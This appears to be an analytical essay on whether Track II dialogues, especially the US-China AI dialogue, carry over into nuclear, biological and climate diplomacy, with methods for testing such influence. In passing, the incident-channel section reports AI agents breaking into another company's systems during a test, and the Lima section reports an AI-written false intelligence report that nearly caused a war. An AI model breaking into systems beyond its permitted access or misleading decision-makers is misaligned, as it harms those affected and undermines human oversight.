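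Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives, on water and on Jerusalem, chosen regardless of whether they had succeeded. They influenced how the official negotiations were conducted more than what the negotiators agreed. She found only one occasion on which ideas reached the outcome, when the organisers had worked effectively to pass them on, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders were willing to act. Transfer was harder when people or ideas from a dialogue reached only one side's negotiators.

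Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004. The organisers they interviewed had firm but untested beliefs about what makes ideas transfer to official policy, and did little planning for it. Projects meant to produce ideas for an agreement fell from 28 during the peace process to 9 after the violence of 2000. Unofficial diplomacy seems to flourish when official diplomacy is going well, so a common cause may explain progress in both.

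Scholars disagree about how much the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a group of national committees of experts, has influenced governments. Simon (2001), in *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific*, found some evidence that the council had brought governments new ideas and early warnings and helped them reach consensus. In *When does track two matter?* (2010), David Capie used interviews, documents and his own observation of meetings to study the council and an older network of south-east Asian institutes. He found little evidence that the two networks had caused the institutional changes others credited to them, and persuasive evidence that their influence had declined. Both scholars could be right about their own periods. Capie thought unofficial ideas were most likely to reach official policy in times of change, when officials are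 looking for new ones.

Scholars also have no agreed definition of Track II. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* records the complaint that this leaves the field open to amateurish work and lets critics condemn the whole field on the basis of unrepresentative cases. Without a shared definition, two authors can also count successes differently.

Influence would be hard to trace even with a perfect definition. An official may come across the same proposal in a private dialogue, in a newspaper and from a colleague, and later remember none of these sources. The effects on participants may also fade. Fisher and colleagues report that dialogues usually increase trust and empathy, but that studies disagree about whether these gains last once people return home to a continuing conflict.

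### Oslo, and a hundred meetings on regional security

The talks that produced the 1993 Oslo accord are the most famous case of unofficial dialogue reaching official policy. Israel's official negotiations with a Palestinian delegation in Washington had stalled, and the Israeli government did not deal openly with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). In January 1993 two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting PLO representatives in Norway. By March the two sides had a draft declaration. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, followed the talks from the start but could have disowned them.

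In May the Israeli government sent a senior diplomat, and officials negotiated the final text, which the two sides signed in Washington that September. The unofficial talks had let Israel test proposals it could later deny, and had given officials a draft to work from. Only the Israelis had needed an unofficial route, because the PLO had sent senior officials from the beginning. The Israeli government, elected the year before, also wanted an agreement, so the academics did not have to persuade a reluctant government.

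The unofficial talks led to an official accord, but not to a lasting peace. Some critics think the secrecy that made the accord possible also left it with too little public support.

Kaye's study of Middle Eastern security dialogues covers a much larger effort that achieved less. Official talks on regional arms control broke down in 1995 after a dispute between Egypt and Israel over Israel's nuclear weapons, but unofficial talks continued. About 750 people, 200 of them from the military, took part in roughly 100 events during the 1990s. Many learned to discuss security in similar terms, and senior Egyptian officials and Iranian advisers later used some of this language in speeches.

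But the meetings produced no regional arms control agreement and no change in military doctrine. Kaye thinks they were weakest at spreading ideas beyond the participants. Defending cooperation with Israel was dangerous in Arab countries, Israelis feared that cooperating would make them look weak, and much of the money came from Western governments. Some participants left with a worse opinion of the other side.

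She found that more ideas reached official policy in South Asia, where India and Pakistan adopted several measures that private groups had discussed first, including notice of missile tests. The bond between Vajpayee and Sharif may explain why the two governments accepted that measure during the weekend at Lahore, but it may have been ready for them to accept because of earlier unofficial work. Other ideas made less progress. The governments took up a plan that a private group had promoted for a pipeline to carry Iranian gas to Pakistan and India, but India later withdrew.

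The difference between Oslo and the regional talks fits Çuhadar's and Capie's findings, since transfer happened where a government was already looking for a way to make progress. But political willingness is easy to recognise after a success, so it would be a more useful condition if researchers measured it before they knew the result.

### The unofficial dialogues on AI

Brookings and Tsinghua have held a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. It brings together former officials such as Edelman and Ryan Hass, who worked on China in the Obama White House, and security scholars such as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. Participants have heard concerns about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

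Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Not all are between Chinese and Americans. The 12 include the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for scientists, whose participants know more about AI and less about diplomacy than those in the Brookings group.

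Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial AI work to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject.

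This was a tiny poll, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that Track II proposals may stall because they look unrealistic to the officials who would have to negotiate them, even when Track II participants think they are ready. The participants may understand the technology better, or they may just have less experience of failed talks with China.

### Where the Lima statement came from

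The statement Biden and Xi made in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons is the best candidate in AI diplomacy for official policy that came from unofficial dialogue. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written between the two presidents' meeting in November 2023 and their officials' meeting in Geneva, urged the governments to seek early successes, including a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The presidents agreed on almost exactly that within a year.

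However, the roadmap recommended that American officials pursue something they already wanted. In March 2021, a commission that Congress had created to study AI and national security recommended that Washington publicly affirm this policy and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in such decisions.

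The White House also pointed to the official channel, presenting the AI passage in its summary of the Lima meeting as building on the governments' own dialogue. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* likewise says that the May 2024 round produced the agreement, and Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command that year. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context, outsiders had little left to prepare.

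When Edelman and Hass discussed the value of their dialogue in July 2026, they did not mention the Lima statement, though they had reason to claim credit for the dialogue. Hass called the official meeting of 2024 "shambolic" and said the two delegations had arrived with different expectations. This suggests that five years of unofficial talks had done little to inform the official one, since private participants could at least have warned each government what the other wanted to discuss.

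The American position therefore did not originate in unofficial work. Such work might still have influenced China's position, since Chinese scholars had years to hear the argument from Americans and explain it at home. The best evidence for this would be a memoir or an internal paper in which a Chinese official connected Beijing's decision to those conversations.

### The 2026 agenda in earlier papers

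Xiao and other Chinese scholars had written about most of the subjects on the 2026 agenda before the two governments announced anything on them.

| Subject | Earlier unofficial proposal | Official step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping advanced models from terrorists and criminals | Xiao, 12 May | Bessent named it as the aim of the talks at the time of the Beijing summit, 13–15 May |
| Warning each other of AI incidents | Xiao, 12 May; Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, 14 May | The governments agreed on a channel in September |
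| Comparing ways to test models | Xiao, 12 May; Cai, 14 May | Bessent described the plan on 10 November |
| Human control of military AI | The Brookings roadmap, before May 2024, on nuclear launches | Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding in November |

When an unofficial proposal appears before a similar official position, the timing is weak evidence of influence. Xiao's May article appeared the day before Trump's visit began, too late to have shaped Bessent's position, though he or his staff could have heard the same idea earlier. Unofficial authors have also proposed so many things that almost any official agenda would match some of them. Xiao, for example, would like the governments to discuss lists of infrastructure that neither may attack, labels for AI-generated content, and the protection of children.

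The incident channel is the strongest of these cases. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggested on 3 September that the two governments designate emergency contact points for AI. American officials proposed their alert system a little over two weeks later. But they also had a more obvious reason to want one, because in July agents built by OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Xiao herself cited the incident to argue for better communication. It could have led a scholar in Beijing and officials in Washington to similar conclusions independently.

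Wording copied from a Track II paper into the governments' protocol for the channel would be stronger evidence than a shared subject.

Xiao writes that the main obstacles to the official talks are political and that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions, so she does not think a shortage of ideas is holding the talks back. If she is right, a few months without new sanctions would help the talks more than additional unofficial papers would.

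### From AI to other dangers

One proposal in the Brookings roadmap could have led to spillover from AI diplomacy into health and climate cooperation. Chinese and American researchers could share data to study disease and climate risks, but both governments worry about giving a rival genetic information or detailed images of their territory. The roadmap suggested that experts develop standards for sharing such data, perhaps using techniques that let a model learn from records without revealing them. If an AI dialogue had produced those standards, health and climate officials could have used them. The measures Bessent has described do not include such standards.

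Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who hopes that AI talks will build strategic trust, wants to extend the Lima commitment to Britain, France and Russia and take it to the United Nations. Doing so would bring a commitment on AI into nuclear diplomacy, but would be another case of overlap unless it led to work on nuclear forces themselves.

Unofficial dialogues may influence policy more through their participants than through the texts they produce. Edelman and Xiao appeared together at a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva in the summer of 2026, before an audience that included disarmament officials. They and their colleagues are mostly specialists in foreign policy and security, so they could move to nuclear questions more easily than a computer scientist could. If a future president gave one of the Americans responsibility for China policy, a Tsinghua colleague from the AI dialogue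 might help to restart the suspended nuclear consultations. Researchers would then have to find out whether the two got to know each other through the AI dialogue, because people who hold such posts often have contacts in Beijing from earlier government work. Hass, for instance, helped to run Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015, years before the AI dialogue began.

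## How to tell carry-over from coincidence

If American and Chinese officials meet more often about nuclear weapons after their AI dialogue begins, the dialogue may have helped, or something else may have caused both. To tell the difference, a researcher needs a good record of what the two governments did on each issue and an estimate of what they would have done without the AI dialogue.

### What the records miss

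The most detailed records come from software that extracts who did what to whom from news reports. If a newspaper reports that China suspended climate talks with the United States, the software records the date, the two countries and the type of act. Two datasets built this way, ICEWS and GDELT, also score each type of act from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative, so anyone can average the scores for a month.

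The POLECAT event dataset replaced ICEWS in 2023. Scarborough's *POLECAT Documentation* describes it as covering over a thousand sources in seven languages. POLECAT labels the context of each event, which could help researchers separate nuclear contacts from trade. But according to Parus Analytics, a data consultancy, only US government users can read the underlying articles, so other researchers cannot easily check the labels.

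All these systems depend on the news, which covers summits heavily and routine technical work hardly at all. They also score an act by its type, not its importance, so a promise to hold talks can get the same score whether the subject is missiles or panda loans. ICBe uses written histories of international crises instead. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, 2024) reports that the dataset captures more of the real events than existing datasets and includes fewer false ones. But ICBe would miss most cooperation that happens outside a crisis.

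Treaty collections record formal commitments, but not whether governments kept them. They also leave out unwritten understandings, such as the one on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. Two countries can also share many treaties by coincidence. If they sign 80 and 70 of 100 environmental treaties at random, they will share about 56. *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021) therefore counts a tie between two countries only if they share more treaties than a chance model predicts.

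Votes in the UN General Assembly show what governments want. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses votes from 1946 to 2012 to place countries on a single line by their position on the US-led liberal order. It accounts for what each vote was about, because otherwise a change in the UN's agenda could look like a change in a country's views. The measure can help show whether two governments' general outlooks have converged. It is much less useful for detecting cooperation, because two governments can vote against each other for decades and still answer each other's emergency calls.

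Researchers can also count meetings, but a count gives a photo opportunity the same weight as three days of technical work. Expert indices add judgement. Tsinghua University, for example, scores China's relations with major powers from −9 to 9. But a single score for a whole relationship hides differences between issues, and experts may raise it because they have heard that the AI talks went well. Using the higher score as evidence that the AI talks had improved the relationship would then be circular.

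### Does one agreement make others likelier?

*Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (Kinne 2013) uses treaty records to study how agreements between two countries affect later agreements. Kinne's data cover 1,709 agreements made between the Second World War and 1980: 475 on military matters other than alliances, 413 on trade in commodities, 486 on science and 335 on fisheries. He stopped at 1980 because some governments publish their lists of treaties years or decades late. He counted two countries as tied if an agreement between them had come into force within the past three years.

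Kinne expected countries to prefer signing agreements with their partners' partners. If the United States and China each have an agreement with Japan, each can see that Japan trusts the other enough to sign, and can see what terms the other will accept. The lack of a direct agreement can also start to cause problems. In 2000, a new agreement with Japan kept most Chinese fishing boats out of Japanese waters. Many moved to waters where South Koreans fished, and China and South Korea had their own agreement in force within about a year.

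In Kinne's model, countries take turns proposing agreements. The proposing country scores every possible partner using f = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …, where each s measures something such as trade, distance or the number of shared partners, and each β is the weight countries give it. The country tends to propose to the partner with the highest score, with some randomness, and the two sign only if the partner also benefits. A computer simulates this process repeatedly, adjusting the weights until the simulated network of agreements resembles the real one.

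The estimated weight on shared partners was 0.5493. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives 1.73, so a country was 73 per cent more likely to choose a partner for each additional partner the two had in common, other things being equal. With five shared partners, an agreement was about 15 times as likely as with none. One more shared partner raised the probability by 76 per cent for military agreements, 75 per cent for commodities, 121 per cent for science and nearly 300 per cent for fisheries.

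These results do not show that cooperation on one issue leads to cooperation on another. Kinne's separate analysis of fisheries, for example, looked only at how earlier fisheries agreements affected later ones. When he combined the four issues, a military agreement could contribute to a later scientific one, but he did not measure how often that happened. His combined measure also records only whether two countries have *any* recent agreement. If the United States and China signed an AI agreement and then a nuclear one a year later, the second would not count as a new tie.

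Kinne and Peinhardt (2024), in *Bilateral treaty networks*, directly tested whether cooperation on one issue affects cooperation on another. They studied two kinds of agreement between 1990 and 2010: investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, and defence cooperation agreements, which cover activities such as joint exercises and military research. An investment treaty made a defence agreement between the same two countries about 95 per cent more likely, but a defence agreement made an investment treaty about 21 per cent less likely.

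Kinne and Peinhardt attribute the difference to what governments want from each kind of partner. Countries that export capital want investment partners who will accept their terms, but defence partners expect to be treated more like equals. If general goodwill led to both kinds of agreement, each should have become more likely after the other, so the opposite results count against that explanation. The results do not rule out every common cause. Rich countries often cooperate on defence but rarely sign investment treaties with one another, and Kinne and Peinhardt's adjustment for similar incomes may not fully remove this effect.

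Results differ for other pairs of issues. Kinne and Bunte (2020), in *Guns or Money?*, concluded that defence agreements and government loans between two countries largely support each other, partly because governments deliberately link them. An effect found for defence and investment may therefore not hold for AI and pandemics, and an effect of one issue on another may not hold in reverse.

### How coincidence can look like carry-over

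Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit to start AI talks and restore military contacts. American and Chinese defence officials resumed their policy talks in January 2024, four months before the first AI meeting. The AI meeting cannot have caused the earlier defence talks, but the presidents' wish for better relations could have caused both. If the AI meeting had come first, a common cause would have been much easier to miss.

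Influence can also run the other way. The American and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, and officials may use it as a model for the AI incident channel. If they did, and the militaries later improved their link, an observer might credit the AI channel with the improvement even though the military link had influenced the AI channel first.

A researcher who starts with a summit's list of results sees only the issues governments agreed on. The September 2026 list, for example, would make AI look like part of a broad advance, because it leaves out subjects on which negotiators made no progress. Governments make a similar selection when they put the easiest subjects on the agenda first, just as friendly countries join more organisations together.

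When two policy areas overlap, a researcher can mistake one achievement for two. For example, a joint test of whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen would belong to both AI and biological security, so the researcher should count it only once.

Counting announcements can also overstate how much cooperation took place. An event dataset could record the announcements of the AI dialogue in May and September 2026, and Trump's claim of "joint guardrails" in November, as separate acts of cooperation, although nobody had publicly reported a working session.

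### Comparing the changes

To test for carry-over, a researcher should name the target issues and say what should change on each before looking at the results. Suppose the two governments work on 20 issues, and each issue has a 10 per cent chance of improving in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI. If the issues are independent, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A researcher who chose the target afterwards could mistake that improvement for carry-over.

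The researcher also needs comparison issues that are affected by the general state of relations but not by the AI talks. The return of illegal migrants is a good candidate. It is sensitive to political tension, since China suspended work on it in August 2022 because of Taiwan, and it has no obvious technical connection to AI. Farm trade would be a poor choice because Bessent handles both trade and AI for Washington.

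The invented numbers below show why this comparison matters.

| Official contacts per year | Before the AI talks | After the AI talks began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Return of migrants | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0 |

Nuclear contacts have tripled, from 2 to 6 a year, but contacts about migrants have also risen by 4, so the estimated effect of the AI talks is zero. If contacts about migrants had risen by only 1, the estimated effect would be 3 extra nuclear contacts a year.

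This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that the two issues would have changed by the same amount without the AI talks. The researcher should check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If nuclear contacts were already growing faster, a later gap could just be the old trend continuing.

The issues should also start from similar levels. If contacts about migrants had gone from 8 to 12, they would still have risen by 4, but by 50 per cent instead of 200 per cent. The researcher would then have to decide whether to compare numbers or percentages, preferably before seeing the results.

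The AI talks must also not have harmed the comparison issue. If officials cancelled meetings about migrants to make time for AI, nuclear contacts would look better by comparison even if the AI talks had not helped them. Using several comparison issues makes this mistake less likely.

Comparing China with another country provides a further check. If American nuclear contacts with Russia increased as much as those with China, Trump's general interest in nuclear talks would explain the increase better than an AI dialogue with Beijing would.

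Even a careful comparison of this kind gives weak evidence when there are only a few meetings a year, because one cancellation can change the result, so researchers also have to look at what the meetings achieved and how the decisions came about.

### From a meeting to a verified promise

The table ranks possible outcomes, using notice of missile launches as an example.

| Level | Outcome | Example |
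|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials meet | Nuclear specialists discuss missile launches |
| 2 | Governments make a specific commitment | Each promises a day's notice of certain launches |
| 3 | They put the arrangement in place | Named offices test the line and agree on a format |
| 4 | They carry out the commitment | China sends a notice before a launch |
| 5 | Someone verifies it | American sensors show that China gave notice of every launch covered |

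Researchers should compare the same level on each issue, such as signed commitments on nuclear weapons with signed commitments on migrants. They should not add the levels together, because ten meetings do not amount to one verified commitment. By late November 2026 the AI incident channel had reached level 2 at most, and arguably not even that, because the governments had not defined what counted as an incident. It would be odd to credit the channel with level 4 results on another issue unless something else in the AI talks could explain them.

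The higher levels are also harder to observe. Governments may keep launch notices secret, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that nobody sent them. A researcher should record such cases as unknown rather than as failures.

### Following decisions back to their source

The relevant date is when officials made the decision, which may be months before they announced it. Summits bunch announcements together, so two agreements signed on the same afternoon may have different histories. The researcher should also set a period in which to expect an effect. A copied testing method could spread within a year, but Ide found that the effects of environmental cooperation were most likely after five to ten years.

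The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described two tests of evidence that are useful here. In a *hoop test*, a claim fails if the evidence is missing but gains little support if it is present. Timing is a hoop test because the AI work must come before the decision it supposedly influenced, but so will many other events. *Smoking-gun* evidence strongly supports a claim when found, though its absence proves little.

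Strong evidence of carry-over might be an official who moved from the AI talks to nuclear talks and brought a reporting procedure with her. It might also be wording copied from an AI protocol into a biological agreement, as long as the two texts didn't both take it from an older document, such as a military agreement. Officials from the AI talks have a reason to exaggerate their influence, so the best witnesses are people in the nuclear or biological negotiations who have nothing to gain from giving them credit.

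Several findings would count against a claim that AI talks helped nuclear diplomacy:

- Comparison issues improved just as much over the same period.
- Officials had settled the nuclear step before the relevant AI work took place.
- The people who negotiated the nuclear step had no contact with the AI talks, and used none of their texts or methods.
- Nuclear work continued unchanged after the AI talks stopped.

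The second finding would be enough to reject the claim for that step. The last would be weaker evidence against it, because a method copied from the AI talks could remain in use after they ended. If nuclear contacts fell while comparison issues held steady, the AI talks may have crowded out nuclear work.

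## What has followed the AI talks in nuclear, biological and climate diplomacy

The United States and China were already talking about nuclear weapons and climate change when they agreed to talk about AI in November 2023. Their arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November, and the two governments published a joint climate statement on 14 November. Biden and Xi agreed to the AI talks the next day, when they met near San Francisco.

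After three years, the AI dialogue has the support of both presidents. Nuclear officials meet quietly on the sidelines of larger conferences, the two governments have abandoned most of their climate cooperation, and the United States has left the World Health Organization (WHO). The AI talks are very unlikely to have caused this decline, because most of it happened while they were stalled. It is harder to say whether they have helped with the few improvements since May 2026, nearly all of which concern nuclear weapons.

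| Date | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks | First US-China arms control meeting in nearly five years |
| May–July 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | China suspends the consultations |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | The same statement |
| February 2026 | No talks | New START expires, and Washington accuses China of secret tests |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue | Xi and Putin criticise American nuclear policy |
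| July 2026 | No reported working session | China tests a missile, and Washington complains of short notice |
| September 2026 | Agreement on a standing dialogue and an incident channel | Quiet talks on testing continue, and Xi rejects three-way negotiations |
| November 2026 | Unwritten understanding on military AI | China, Russia and the United States promise a dialogue |

### The Lima statement

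On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

The Lima statement covers only the last step before a launch. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that AI could mislead the people who take that step, by reporting an attack that isn't happening or by recommending escalation. It mentions a false intelligence report, written by AI, that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because of such a report would not violate the statement.

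The statement did not lead to wider nuclear talks, and the consultations China had suspended that July stayed suspended. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, recalls that nuclear specialists asked why they should take on AI when they had so many other problems. Their complaint is consistent with AI crowding out other work, though Vaddi does not name any nuclear negotiation that suffered.

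The governments did not take the principle to the United Nations either. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, none of the nuclear-armed states supported it, and they complained that its vague language could restrict military development.

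The idea has instead spread from nuclear weapons to AI in general. China's account of the September 2026 summit included the principle that people must keep AI under control, which War on the Rocks describes as an echo of Lima. That month two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals that borrow from nuclear diplomacy, including a military hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two governments could use the same term but leave very different decisions to machines.

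### From New START to quiet talks on testing

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia lost its limits on deployed warheads and its inspections, which Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, credits with helping them avoid worst-case assumptions. In practice, the inspections had ended years earlier. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation.

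Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. WTOP News' *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026) reports that, the day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said American and Russian negotiators had agreed to start new talks quickly. The same day, Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, accused China of secretly conducting nuclear explosions, which China denied. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads.

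Washington wanted nuclear talks with Beijing before the AI talks began, so the AI talks cannot explain that interest. Trump tried to bring China into a three-way treaty in his first term, and he raised the subject again within days of returning to office in January 2025.

The accusation about testing gave the two governments something specific to discuss. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported undisclosed talks in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*WSJ*, 2026). The Americans proposed radiation and seismic sensors to check for tests, because the international monitoring network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT but much smaller ones are harder to catch. They also proposed advance notice of ballistic missile launches.

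Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* carries a CNN report that Chinese officials were the first to suggest that China and the United States visit each other's nuclear laboratories. American officials were willing to discuss visits to test sites too. Paul Dean, a former American arms control official, said such visits would be "an extremely valuable confidence-building measure". They would also be a stronger signal than another statement, because each country would let a rival's experts into some of its most sensitive buildings.

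The AI talks are more likely to have encouraged this than anything else so far, but there is no evidence that they did. Working-level officials have discussed nuclear matters mostly alongside meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, whereas Bessent has handled AI through his trade contacts. Scripps News dates the Chinese suggestion to 2026 but doesn't give a month, so it may have come before Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart the AI talks.

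Other nuclear news from those months was bad. Xi received Putin in Beijing within days of Trump's visit, and the two condemned American nuclear policy and planned to cooperate on AI, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N policy at summit* (2026). On 6 July, seven weeks after agreeing to an AI dialogue with the United States, China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. A State Department official complained that some countries received no warning and the rest "only two hours' notice at best", according to Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China replied that it had given the United States and others proper notice.

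### What the three presidents signed in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit between the three countries' leaders. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their agreement, which has four points, on UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the legal immunity of state officials, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

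Trump, Xi and Putin set no date for the dialogue, named nobody to lead it and accepted no limits on their arsenals. Reagan and Gorbachev first used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* (2026), Michael Froman, the council's president, judged that appearances had mattered more than substance.

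Eurasia Review's opinion article *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* takes a more favourable view. It treats a promise of talks that includes China as progress compared with February, when the old limits had just ended and the three governments had never met as a group. But it says the summit will prove historic only if the G20 meeting in December names negotiators and China exports more refined fuel in early 2027.

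Xi's published remarks also gave some grounds for hope, because, as the Arms Control Association noticed, they left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. He may have left it out only to be a courteous host, since he had cited the size of the two larger arsenals in resisting three-way talks in Washington two months before. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis.

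*Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, published by the Polish defence website Portal Obronny, argues that because China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, its small force has to survive an enemy's attack, and secrecy helps protect it. Inspections would help the United States target that force. If this is right, China's reluctance comes from its military plans, and better personal relations or a successful AI dialogue would do little to change it. China's suggestion of laboratory visits counts somewhat against the argument, though visiting a laboratory reveals less than visiting a missile base.

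The most practical next step would be for the United States and China to agree to notify each other before missile launches. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* points out that Russia already has such an agreement with each of them. China could also set up a round-the-clock office to pass on these notices, as Russia and the United States have.

### Was AI part of the nuclear discussion?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met separately, but it is unclear whether they also discussed it in their three-way meeting with Putin. The Arms Control Association lists the subjects of that meeting, drawing on the Chinese account and Putin's press conference. They include Ukraine, the Middle East, Korea, the law of the sea and the International Criminal Court, but not AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the declaration contains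 no such pledge.

AI may have been on the agenda beforehand. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three governments were seeking an agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) listed this commitment among the results that would count as productive, along with senior-level channels on AI and nuclear risk. The declaration includes neither the commitment nor the channels.

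Drawing on the same newspaper report, the Bulgarian news site Pogled.info argues that China will not negotiate over warhead numbers but is willing to discuss rules for new technology, so Washington can use AI to draw it into three-way talks on nuclear stability. This is a reasonable account of how carry-over could work, but Pogled.info gives no evidence that American officials had such a plan, and it admits in a second article that nobody had officially confirmed a text on AI. In Shenzhen, China agreed to a nuclear dialogue without any published commitment on AI, so its participation does not seem to have depended on AI.

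Analysts who study nuclear weapons explain the pledge without reference to the AI talks. ECFR attributes it to Trump's long-standing wish for an agreement with Russia and China, and sees his approach to China as a continuation of Biden's. The AI talks are also unlikely to explain Russia's participation, since Russia isn't part of them.

War on the Rocks describes a Cold War channel that grew to serve other purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, which eventually led to the nuclear risk reduction centres they agreed on in 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used the link to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The new AI channel could one day also carry warnings about missiles or diseases, but it would first have to work for AI.

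### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

The understanding on military AI dates from the same week, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Trump told NBC only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

Bessent also described it in two ways that differ in meaning. According to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times reports that he said in the same interview that no *major* operation should start without a person. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends drones that choose their own targets. The first version would forbid this because the drones are making military decisions without a human, while the second would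 allow it because a human started the operation.

Trump's other remarks do not make clear which version he meant. He said both leaders want regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA reports that he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may simply follow a machine's recommendation. China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their enemies, which makes a slow human check less attractive to them.

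In the same interview, Bessent mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons. He presented it as another subject of the trip and did not suggest that agreement on AI had made it easier. Even in its stronger version, the understanding would mainly apply the Lima principle to a wider range of weapons, so it would be another overlap between AI and war.

### Disease and biological weapons

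Cooperation on pandemics had mostly broken down before the AI dialogue restarted. Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration also rejected new amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules under which governments report outbreaks. China, by contrast, promised the WHO an extra 500 million dollars over five years.

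The United States stopped negotiating the WHO pandemic agreement before the other members adopted it in May 2025. Those members left the most difficult subject, the sharing of pathogen samples and data, to an annex. In return for quick access to these, participating manufacturers would reserve about a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests for the WHO to distribute, with at least half of that share free. The agreement cannot open for signature until the members adopt the annex, and 60 governments must then ratify it before it takes effect.

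Whatever other governments decide about the annex, it will not bind the United States, which has begun negotiating its own health agreements with African governments. The United States and China would therefore need some other arrangement for sharing pathogens with each other. Their quarrel over COVID-19 makes one harder to reach. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic, and China replied within days with a paper suggesting the virus might have started in the United States. In May Trump ended federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in China.

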